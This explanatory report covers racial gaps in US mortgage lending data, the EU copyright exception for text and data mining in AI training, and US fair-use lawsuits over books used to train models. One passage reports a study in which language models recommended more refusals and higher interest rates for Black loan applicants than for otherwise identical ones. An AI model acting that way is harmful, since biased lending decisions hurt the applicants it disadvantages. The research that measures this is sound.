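The industry's main objection was that the analysis left out credit scores. The Mortgage Bankers Association said that regulators don't judge fair lending from gaps in the public data alone. Fairway, one of seven lenders that The Markup singled out, said its own analysis, which included credit, had found no significant gap. The objection is serious because, among applicants for the most common type of mortgage without government insurance, the median score was 724 for Black applicants and 759 for White applicants. But the public couldn't check Fairway's analysis, and The Markup couldn't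 have used credit scores because the bureau withheld them, as some industry commenters had urged.

The findings still had some effect. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, warned lenders that they "cannot rely on the algorithms and approval formulas they've been using" (The Markup, *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage Lending Industry*, 2021). That October, federal officials cited The Markup's investigation when they announced new enforcement against redlining (*Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement*, 2021). Regulators, who have the missing fields, can use a statistical gap to decide where to look, though the gap doesn't prove that any lender broke the law.

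### The study that used credit scores

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), who had access to the complete file, studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run all the applications through automated underwriting systems, which estimate the risk of a loan and recommend whether to approve it. These systems are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but lenders can overrule them, and prejudice could affect the decision at that point.

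The economists first compared refusal rates without adjustment. They then compared applicants with the same automated recommendation, and finally also adjusted for credit score, debts, loan size, income, lender and other details. The table gives the gap in refusal rates between each group and White applicants, in percentage points.

| Group | No adjustment | Same automated recommendation | Other details added |
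| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

A well-known study of lending in Boston in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants after similar adjustments. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unequal treatment by lenders has fallen greatly since.

Lenders refused about 8% of White applicants, so with a gap of 2 points they would refuse about 10% of similar Black applicants. The odds of refusal would then be about 1.3 times as high for Black applicants, compared with 1.8 times in The Markup's analysis. The missing fields probably explain much of the difference between these figures, but perhaps not all of it, because the economists also included refinancing and government-backed loans. The 2-point gap is not trivial, since it amounts to about 13,500 additional refusals across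 the roughly 676,000 applications from Black people in the study.

Some of those refusals may have had reasons that even the complete file doesn't show, such as low savings. The automated systems consider savings, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants with the same recorded details. Since the systems can't use race, Bhutta and colleagues infer that the applicants differed in other ways that matter to lenders.

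They also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how likely each was to refuse White applicants with the same finances. In the strictest third, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points, compared with 0.7 in the least strict third. A strict savings requirement, applied equally to everyone, could produce this pattern if Black applicants have less saved. The economists therefore think the 2-point gap overstates unequal treatment, and they kept this conclusion in the *Journal of Finance* version (2025).

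This is good evidence about Black applicants, but the explanation works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the automated systems found almost no hidden difference in risk between them and similar White applicants. Lenders often attribute the unexplained refusals, especially of these two groups, to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Those may be honest reasons, but a loan officer who helps White customers more with their paperwork would produce the same records. In a separate survey, Black borrowers were far more likely than White borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork.

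Adjusting for credit scores makes sense for testing whether a lender treats two people with the same score alike. But Black applicants' scores averaged 685, compared with 726 for White applicants, and Bhutta and colleagues accept that part of this difference may come from discrimination elsewhere, such as in jobs, or from the effects of past discrimination. For example, a family that redlining kept from owning a house has less to fall back on when a bill arrives. A lender can pass on that disadvantage even if it treats everyone with the same score identically.

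### Who should see the credit scores

The public can find a racial gap in the mortgage data but can't tell how much of it comes from credit risk. Withholding fields such as credit scores protects applicants' privacy, but it also means that any lender can claim the missing scores would explain its refusals, and a lender that doesn't discriminate can't use the public data to prove it.

One option is to let vetted researchers use the complete file, perhaps on a secure research platform. The CFPB considered such a programme for academic, industry and community researchers but left it undecided in its 2018 guidance. Consumer groups supported it, while two industry commenters feared misuse or a data breach.

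In practice, much of the best evidence has come from inside the government. Bhutta and colleagues worked for the Federal Reserve. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, who wrote *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), worked for a federal bank regulator and also had data on applicants' creditworthiness. The housing regulator, FHFA, used its own database for *Racial and Ethnic Mortgage Rate Disparities, 2000-2023*. That paper found that borrowers in mostly Black and Hispanic tracts paid higher interest rates than similarly qualified borrowers in mostly White ones every year from 2000 to 2022, but not in 2023.

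Vetting would probably favour universities over reporters on deadline, neighbourhood housing groups and refused applicants deciding whether to sue. The Act is meant to inform citizens as well as officials. Federal officials drew the redlining maps, so people whose grandparents lived in redlined areas have some reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on the government's choice of researchers.

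The bureau could let outsiders analyze the records without releasing them. A reporter could send in a statistical model, and staff could run it on the complete file and return only aggregate results. The Markup could have added credit scores to its 17 factors this way and published the result. This would take staff time, and someone would have to check that the results didn't expose individuals, but it would answer the lenders' objection directly.

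Publishing scores in broad bands, such as 680 to 719, would reveal less about applicants than publishing percentiles, which the bureau rejected because they would reveal nearly as much as the scores themselves. The bureau already publishes debt ratios partly in bands. Wide bands would hide some real differences in risk, though far fewer than publishing no scores. Publishing scores only for refused applicants would be fairly safe, because they are so hard to identify, but it would be useless without successful applicants' scores for comparison.

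Researchers who test software can avoid the problem by making up the credit scores. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models real loan applications after varying the race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical applicants, although the researchers found that the disparities could be eliminated. Such an experiment can test a program before a bank uses it, but it can't show how loan officers treated past applicants.

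### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked for comments on extending the mortgage data collection, according to PolicyRisk's *CFPB Seeks Input on Ongoing Mortgage Data Collection* (2026). For 2026 it also made a routine inflation adjustment, raising the asset limit for exempt banks from $58 million to $59 million.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has cut back a similar scheme for small-business loans, which Congress also ordered in 2010. It proposed the changes in *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025) and issued the final rule on 1 May 2026. Lenders will not have to report why they refused a loan or what they charge for one, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB final rule narrows small business lending data collection requirements*. They have until January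 2028 to comply. The bureau says it intends to add more data later, just as the mortgage file grew over decades. Until then, researchers will be able to see from these records whom lenders refused, but not whether Black and White business owners paid different rates.

In November 2025 the bureau also proposed to stop recognising claims of "disparate impact" under its equal-credit rules. These claims concern policies that treat everyone alike but harm one group more without a good business reason. Bhutta and colleagues noted that strict lenders' extra requirements might cause such harm, though they did not try to measure it. Public data are better at revealing this kind of harm than at proving that a loan officer was prejudiced, so the proposed change would make the mortgage file less useful in equal-credit cases.

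In June 2026 the bureau withdrew a 2020 opinion on special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that have had trouble getting loans. It said it wanted to remove potentially confusing language before the equal-credit revision (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). The bureau was also short of staff that month, according to *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB* (Nunes, 2026).

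When the Federal Reserve economists' early results came out, ABA Banking Journal (2022), a bankers' magazine, reported their warning that, despite the progress they had found, open discrimination might return if the government relaxed its enforcement of fair-lending law.

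## The European copyright exception for text and data mining

Most of the web pages, books and pictures used to train AI models are copyrighted, and developers seldom ask the owners' permission. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone copy such works for text and data mining unless the owner has refused in advance. Courts have not settled what counts as a refusal or whether the rule covers AI training. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that the rule generally does cover training, but the court has not ruled.

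### Why mining needs an exception

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts. Anyone may read a hundred detective novels, count how often the butler is guilty and publish the total. To produce the same total, a computer has to copy the novels into its memory, and copyright gives owners control over copying.

Some scholars thought judges could solve this by interpreting copyright to cover copying only when somebody uses "the work as the work", for example to read it. But the EU legislature assumed that mining needed an express exception for legal certainty, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*. The European Commission's draft exception covered only research. Margoni and Kretschmer trace the general exception, now the most important rule for AI companies, to a late proposal from the Dutch delegation. It became law more than three years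 before ChatGPT came out.

Articles 3 and 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) contain the copyright exceptions for text and data mining. The directive defines mining broadly, as any automated analysis of digital text and data that aims to generate information.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may mine | research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | anyone |
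| For what purpose | scientific research | any purpose, including profit |
| Which works | those the miner can lawfully access | those the miner can lawfully access |
| Can the owner refuse? | no | yes |
| How long the miner may keep copies | as long as the research needs them, including for checking results | as long as the mining needs them |

Lawful access includes paid subscriptions and web pages that anyone can open, but not breaking through a paywall. Suppose a university and a drug company both subscribe to a chemistry journal whose publisher has refused mining. The university may still mine the journal, because a contract can't override Article 3, but the company may not. Both exceptions cover only the copying needed for analysis, so neither may put the articles online.

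To opt out of the Article 4 exception, rights holders must have "expressly reserved" their rights "in an appropriate manner". For material on the web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. Most of the litigation about opt-outs is about what "machine-readable" means.

### From a web page to a training set

Consider an invented magazine in Lyon with an online article about cycling in the Jura mountains. A company that wants the article for a language model would typically do the following:

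1. The company's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, requests the site's robots.txt. This is a short text file that lists crawlers and the pages they should avoid. The lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /", for instance, ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site.
2. If no such line applies, the crawler downloads the article.
3. Other programs strip out menus and advertisements, discard duplicates and add the text to a training set.
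4. The training program feeds the text to the model in small pieces.

Each step of text and data mining after the first involves copying. A robots.txt file can't block a crawler, and for decades compliance was voluntary. Article 4 gives the file legal force as a reservation of rights. A company that ignores a valid reservation loses the exception, so its copying infringes copyright unless another rule permits it.

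The magazine can still lose control because it has to know which crawlers to name, and new ones keep appearing. Adding the lines in 2026 also does nothing about a copy somebody downloaded in 2023. The magazine could argue that the new reservation applies because training a new model on the old copy requires further copying, but a company working from its own files has no reason to check the website again.

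Copies on other sites are a bigger problem. A regional newspaper may reprint the article under licence, and a reader may paste it into a forum. A crawler that visits those sites checks their robots.txt files, not the magazine's. If a photograph appears on 20 websites and each has a 90% chance of blocking AI crawlers, the chance that at least one doesn't block them is about 88%.

Web archives cause a similar problem, because a developer can get the article from one without visiting the magazine's site. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, regularly copies a large part of the web and lets anyone download the result, which can include the article if the magazine has blocked GPTBot but not Common Crawl's own crawler. Article 4 does not specify whether a reservation on one website also applies to copies of the work on other sites. The reader's copy on the forum is unlawful, but a crawler cannot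 easily detect this.

### Kneschke v LAION

LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description. Developers have used it to train image generators. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a court press release republished by a picture industry association, explains how LAION made the dataset in 2021. LAION took links and descriptions from an American dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It discarded the poor matches and published the links and descriptions for the rest, without the images.

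One of the images LAION downloaded was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. The agency's terms of use prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued LAION for copying the picture.

Hamburg's regional court dismissed the case in September 2024 under the German version of the research exception. It suggested in passing that the agency's terms might have been a valid reservation against miners not covered by that exception, since language models can interpret ordinary sentences.

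In December 2025, the city's higher regional court also ruled for LAION and held that both exceptions applied. It reasoned that checking whether a description fits a picture produces information and is therefore mining, so it did not have to decide whether training is mining too. The court also treated LAION as a research organisation, even though companies can use its dataset, because making results available to everyone is part of an open-source approach.

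The higher court disagreed with the lower one about the reservation. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by Paul Keller, explains that the court required a reservation that software can interpret and act on by skipping the work automatically, not just text that a machine can capture. Kneschke had not shown that software in the second half of 2021 could do this with the agency's terms. The terms also didn't mention mining, so a program would have had to work out whether they covered it.

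Keller doubts that a court would decide the same way about a download made in 2025, and he is probably right. If a language model can read a million words for $1, checking 5,000 words of terms on each of a million websites costs $5,000, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. Mistakes are a stronger objection than cost, since a model that misreads the terms of 1% of those sites gets 10,000 wrong. LAION argued that a reservation should count only if software can find, understand and classify it without risk of misinterpretation. That standard seems too strict, since people also make mistakes when they write robots.txt files.

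Other courts have not settled the matter. In late 2024 an Amsterdam court held that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, though no single format is compulsory. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban stated on an ordinary web page of policies. *Denmark this ruling is important*, a blog post by p4sc4l, reports that an appeal court has since lifted an injunction in what appears to be the same dispute. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case was about training AI.

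Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026, as AFP reported in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. His lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. The argument is weak because LAION made the comparison billions of times and the legal definition sets no minimum. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a reproduction but said the court might have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The German court is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

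Copyright owners have reason to worry about the research exception because they can't opt out of it. A company could let a non-profit copy millions of works despite their owners' reservations and then use the results. LAION's method limits this danger because its dataset contains only links. A company that wants Kneschke's picture must download it again under Article 4 and obey any reservation valid at that time. A research dataset that contained the pictures themselves would not offer this protection.

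### GEMA v OpenAI

ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics, whereas LAION's dataset contained no pictures. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 a Munich regional court ruled for GEMA (LG München I, 2025).

A language model produces song lyrics by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, not by reading them from a stored text file. If it gives each correct word of a 50-word verse a probability of 50%, it will practically never produce the whole verse, but at 99% per word it will do so about 60% of the time. In the Munich case the probabilities were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

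The court therefore held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, even though they were spread over its parameters as numbers and not stored in a separate file. According to PwC's *LG München Urteil GEMA gegen Open AI*, the court reasoned that EU law covers copies "in any form" and that it is enough that people can perceive the work with technical help.

OpenAI relied on the mining exception. The court accepted that the exception covers the copying needed to assemble training data, as in LAION's case, but not the copying in training the model, because lyrics that remain in the finished model don't help anyone discover a pattern. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the model's answers, because users had obtained the lyrics with simple prompts. It left open the possibility that a user who provokes the model into reproducing a work might be responsible instead.

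*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that training records statistical patterns and does not fix an author's expression. Both descriptions may be right about different works. Famous lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, so a model is trained on them repeatedly and can memorize them. It probably can't reproduce the article about the Jura, which appeared in its training data only once or twice. If so, courts would do better to ask whether a model can reproduce the particular work than to decide whether all training is copying.

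The OpenAI case has gone to Munich's higher regional court, so the ruling may not stand. GEMA has won again in the lower court, against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. According to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026), the songs in dispute included "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". The order of 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026), prohibits Suno from copying five works and the chorus of a sixth without GEMA's consent. It also covers copying in the United States for training, and each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. A company that trains its models outside Europe may therefore still be subject to a European court's orders.

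### Like Company v Google and the training question

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice arose from an article on balatonkornyeke.hu, a free, ad-funded news site about Hungary's Lake Balaton run by Like Company. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó hoped to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the chatbot described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article mentioned no pool, and a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

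Like Company sued Google in Budapest under Article 15 of the directive, which gives press publishers a right, separate from copyright, over the online use of their publications by internet services. The company doesn't claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the questions are hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because, in his view, training is not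 an "online use" of a press publication.

Szpunar addressed the hypothetical matters anyway, for completeness. Unlike Bonadio, he thinks training involves copying protected works, but he also thinks the mining exception generally allows it. That second view conflicts with the Munich court's view that the exception stops once the training data are ready. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that some of these views were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

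Szpunar attached two conditions, described in *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers must have lawful access, so they may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, or get around technical barriers. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs in robots.txt, including Google-Extended, a label that lets sites refuse AI training by Google without leaving its search results. Terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. To check whether a developer complied, a copyright owner would have to rely on the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires.

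The condition about pirate sites would not help the Lyon magazine much with the forum copy, because an ordinary cycling forum is not an obviously illegal source, even if one reader has pasted an article there without permission.

Some scholars reject the whole approach. EU law allows exceptions to copyright only in special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that generative uses fail this three-step test, particularly when a model's output replaces the original. Szpunar finds that training passes it. The result depends largely on whether harm caused by a model's output counts against its training. Copying a magazine article to train a model takes no readers away from the magazine, but a chatbot that retells the article may. A court can address that harm by ruling on the chatbot's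 answer.

### Chatbot answers

Szpunar's advice on answers concerns what Gemini actually does, and it is less favourable to Google. Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it fetches current web pages when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them. A publisher can therefore object to an answer even if nobody trained the model on the publisher's articles.

The press publishers' right protects the form of an article and not the news in it, so a chatbot may report, for example, that a singer wants dolphins in Lake Balaton. Szpunar sees a possible infringement if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, such as by getting around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Paraphrasing doesn't automatically make an answer lawful. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent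 in its business model or if it had not taken suitable and effective measures against it.

According to Rijo, Like Company's own example doesn't appear to meet Szpunar's test, because an answer full of invented details about a pool is a poor substitute for the article. A publisher might reasonably be annoyed to see its name attached to invented details, but the test protects publishers only from accurate retellings of their articles.

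Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly agree to let chatbots use them. Szpunar disagreed, partly because Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine and its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may become harder to find in search.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that this undermines Szpunar's claim elsewhere in the opinion that his approach leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need the news. Suppose a local site earns €100,000 a year from advertising and 60% of its readers arrive through Google. If it blocks the crawlers and disappears from search, it could lose €60,000, while Google can usually find the same news elsewhere. The site should therefore accept almost any fee, or even no fee. Schrepel counts 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them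 without a source, and notes that Szpunar ignores the findings of five competition authorities.

His objection is strong for a small site that covers the same news as others, but weaker for a newspaper with exclusive stories or publishers who negotiate together. If the problem is Google's power in search, competition law may address it better than copyright. The Commission had opened a competition investigation into the same conduct eleven months before the opinion.

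The Court of Justice had not ruled by late November 2026, and Cornelißen reports no date for a judgment. The judges often follow the advocate general but don't have to. If they leave the training questions unanswered, as he advises, the first judgment on generative AI will not settle whether Article 4 covers training.

### Consent, payment and the cost of restriction

Many authors and publishers think that developers should have to ask permission first. *KI-Training, Chatbots und Web-Crawling* (Solmecke, 2026), a lawyer's article for German specialist journalists, describes crawlers copying articles without permission to train AI. An opt-out puts the work on the owner, who must know about crawlers, edit the right file and watch for copies. A large publisher can pay someone to do this, but a retired photographer with a few hundred pictures online may never have heard of robots.txt.

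Asking every copyright owner for permission first would be expensive. If a training set contains works by a million owners, and finding and contacting each takes an hour, one person working 1,700 hours a year would need nearly 600 years, before anyone has agreed on a price. Many owners would not answer. A collecting society such as GEMA can license thousands of works in one contract, which would help a lot with music, but nobody represents most of the people who write blogs and forum posts.

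Meta funded *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Biga estimates that unrestricted mining would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035 compared with an opt-in system, in which developers need permission for every work. The present opt-out system would preserve €942 billion of this, or 79%. Biga recommends keeping it and making rightsholders' reservations clearer and machine-readable.

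Meta trains AI models, which is one reason to treat these figures with considerable caution. Another is that they imply that an amount equal to 6 or 7% of the EU's yearly output depends on one copyright rule. That would be true only if models trained on licensed data were much less useful or arrived much later, and such effects are very hard to forecast. Europeans can also use models trained elsewhere, so a strict rule might move training abroad without depriving Europe of most of the benefits. Biga's argument about the cost of obtaining millions of permissions is sound even without these figures.

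The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could leave Europe dependent on AI services from foreign multinationals without resolving whether creators consent or what share of the revenue they receive. Google can afford a licence that costs €50 million a year, but most start-ups and universities cannot. The licence fees also might not reach journalists and photographers, since publishers and agencies often hold the rights.

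### Japan and Britain

Japan gives miners more freedom than the EU does. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses, including data analysis. The exception covers commercial use, and an owner can't withdraw a work just by adding a line to robots.txt. It doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner, and official guidance from 2024 gives the example of copying a database sold for analysis. Nor does it cover training a model in order to reproduce the expression in particular works. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* also lists Singapore among the countries with broad exceptions, while American courts apply fair use.

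Britain considered the European model but has not adopted it. Its existing exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, to let companies mine works as well unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and newspapers campaigned against the proposal, and only about 3% of respondents to the online questionnaire supported it. Such respondents are not typical of the public, but the opposition was hard to ignore, and in 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. A British AI company that wants to train on copyrighted works must therefore still get licences or do the copying abroad.

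### Standards and the Commission's consultations

An opt-out would work better if every website and crawler used the same signals. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, has a group working on a common vocabulary. Keller, who helps to edit its draft, wrote in December 2025 that the work had largely stalled, with only two terms defined and no agreement on either. By then, the network company Cloudflare had launched its own signals for training, use in AI answers and search. A group of mainly American publishers had issued another system, which can also specify a price.

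Keller fears that these systems could lead companies to charge for each visit to an otherwise open website. That would give some publishers an income, but a doctoral student who wanted to analyse a million pages at a tenth of a cent each would have to pay $1,000. Article 3 protects university researchers from a reservation of rights, but it doesn't oblige a website to serve their crawlers for free.

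The European Commission was then consulting on a list of generally accepted opt-out protocols, which developers of general-purpose models would have to respect under the AI Act. By November 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intended to respect a shared robots.txt signal for opting out of training, according to Cornelißen. The Lyon magazine would then not have to name each company's crawler. The signal covers only training, so it wouldn't keep the article out of chatbot answers.

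In autumn 2026 the Commission was also running a broader consultation on copyright, creativity and innovation. In *Key Issues* (2026), a list of demands, the non-profit Creative Commons complains that the scope of both mining exceptions is uncertain and that this discourages public-interest research. It wants a broader research exception that works across borders and covers partnerships between public bodies and companies. It also proposes an opt-out standard with an EU registry, and a levy for a general fund to support open information.

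A registry could partly solve the problem of copies. If Kneschke registered a picture once, developers could compare its digital fingerprint with every image they downloaded from any site. Cropped pictures and quoted passages would be harder to match. A levy would raise money without millions of separate contracts. But Creative Commons doesn't want a levy to give individual owners a right to payment, so its version would not satisfy authors who want to be paid for their own work.

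Creative Commons also wants researchers to be able to publish the datasets they mine, so that others can repeat the analysis. This would be good for science, but publishing whole works would remove the safeguard in LAION's method, because a company could then download a photograph from a university's website without encountering the photographer's reservation. Letting other researchers check the data on a secure research platform would avoid this, though it would be slower and less open than publication.

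Changing the exceptions themselves would need new legislation. Biga points out that the EU's institutions would have to negotiate it and every member state would then have to put it into national law, so the present opt-out is likely to last for some years.

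## American lawsuits over books and legal texts used to train AI

American copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining and no equivalent of the European opt-out. A developer who copies books without permission has to rely on fair use, a doctrine under which courts decide case by case, usually years later, whether unlicensed copying is lawful. Appeals courts approved mining for search and research in 2014 and 2015, and in June 2025 two trial judges ruled that training language models on books was fair use. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's text.

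### The four factors of fair use

The Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors, which Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) list in an article on the legal search case:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education;
- the nature of the copied work (a novel gets stronger protection than a list of facts);
- how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was;
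- the likely effect on the potential market for the work.

Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. A critic who quotes ten lines of a poem to attack them has a different purpose from the poet, while a website that posts the same lines for people to enjoy has the same purpose as the poet.

A judge weighs the fair use factors together instead of counting how many favor each side. If a search engine and a pirate site each copy a whole novel, the second and third factors look equally bad for both, because the novel is creative and they took all of it. But if the search engine only tells people which pages mention Vienna, it has a new purpose (the first factor) and nobody will use it instead of buying the book (the fourth). A court can therefore find its copying fair and the pirate site's unfair. In practice, the first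 and fourth factors decide most cases.

### HathiTrust and Google Books

In 2004 Google began scanning books in university libraries without asking the authors. The universities received copies and pooled them in HathiTrust, a digital library that held more than 10 million volumes when the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued it. Anyone could search the collection for a word. For a book still in copyright, the search gave the page numbers and the number of matches on each page, but none of the text. People who could not read print because of a disability could get the whole book.

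The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held in 2014 that both uses were fair. It reasoned that full-text search was transformative and did not reduce the authors' sales, because a list of page numbers does not serve the same purpose as a book.

Google's own service was a harder case, because Google is a commercial company and showed users passages of about an eighth of a page. Google permanently hid one passage on every page and one whole page in ten. After weeks of searching, people working for the authors could collect no more than 16% of any book, in scattered pieces. The Second Circuit ruled for Google in 2015, though it said the case "tests the boundaries of fair use".

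Scholars could then mine books that they had no right to publish. HathiTrust's research centre released word counts for every page of millions of volumes, and nobody can reconstruct the sentences from these counts. Researchers who need the sentences can use a secure research platform called a "data capsule", and staff check the results before they leave the platform. Ted Underwood, David Bamman and Sabrina Lee used the library to study about 104,000 works of English-language fiction. They reported in 2018 that women wrote about half of the fiction in the mid-nineteenth century but only about a quarter a hundred years later. Finding the copyright owners of all the twentieth-century books would probably have taken longer than the research.

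### Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta

A search index gives facts about books, but a language model can write new text that people may read instead of the books. Two federal judges in San Francisco considered this difference in the same week in June 2025.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, including Library Genesis. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately.

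| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied books to train its models | Yes | Highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books |
| Scanned books it had bought | Yes | It replaced a paper copy with a digital one and did not pass it on |
| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | No | It took copies that it could have bought |

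Anthropic argued that the downloads were fair because they ultimately served a fair purpose. Alsup disagreed that this purpose excused the piracy, partly because Anthropic had kept pirated books for general use even after deciding not to train on them.

This protects authors' sales but gives them very little for the training itself. An author earns one royalty if Anthropic buys a new copy and nothing if it buys a second-hand one, and the training is lawful either way.

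In *Kadrey v Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models. Meta had discussed licences with publishers but downloaded books from pirate libraries instead. Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training fair, but mainly because the authors had made the wrong arguments and presented too little evidence. Llama did not reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract text. Unlike Alsup, Chhabria did not treat the piracy as decisive, because he saw the downloads as a step towards a transformative use.

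Chhabria then described an argument he thought could have won. A model trained on romance novels can help people produce romance novels quickly and cheaply. If thousands go on sale, readers may buy fewer books by human authors, even though no new book copies an old one. Chhabria called this market dilution and expected it to defeat a fair use defense in many cases. He thought it would matter most for types of writing where readers easily accept a substitute, and less for famous authors. But the thirteen authors had hardly mentioned dilution and had no useful evidence of it, so Meta won, in a ruling that covered only their claims.

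### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

Alsup let owners of the pirated books sue together as a class, but only over the piracy. American law sets damages for copyright infringement at $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. The final list had 482,460 works, so a jury could have awarded from about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before the trial.

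Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

The $1.5 billion settlement comes to $3,109 for each of the 482,460 works. Some owners never filed a claim, however, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund, after lawyers' fees and expenses, goes to those who did. They claimed 440,490 works, which raises the figure to $3,405 per work before fees and expenses. If these took 15%, about $2,895 per work would be left. For an ordinary trade book, the author normally splits this equally with the publisher and would receive about $1,450.

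At $15 each, one copy of every book on the list would have cost Anthropic about $7.2 million, so it is paying roughly 200 times what it saved by pirating them. Companies aware of these figures will probably buy the books they use.

Legally, the settlement compensates authors for piracy, not for training, even if the training was what they objected to. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files but keeps its models, which it had little reason to give up after Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. The case ended without an appeal and, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out, without setting a precedent.

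Many authors get no share of the fund. AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* explains that the class included only books that had a standard identification number and were registered in time with the US Copyright Office. American publishers routinely register their books, but a publisher in Nairobi with no American edition probably doesn't, so a Kenyan novelist could find her book in the pirate library and still get nothing. The list of eligible books covers about 7% of the seven million downloads. Duplicates and books out of copyright account for some of the rest, but nobody has published a count of the authors left out.

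Owners who disliked the terms could leave the class and keep their right to sue. They did so for 1,802 works, or about 0.4% of the list. An owner who sued separately could win more, but the lawsuit would cost far more than $3,000.

### Thomson Reuters v ROSS

The appeals court case began with ROSS Intelligence, a much smaller company. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded it to build a search engine for lawyers. A user would type a question in ordinary English, and the program would return relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright in the United States.

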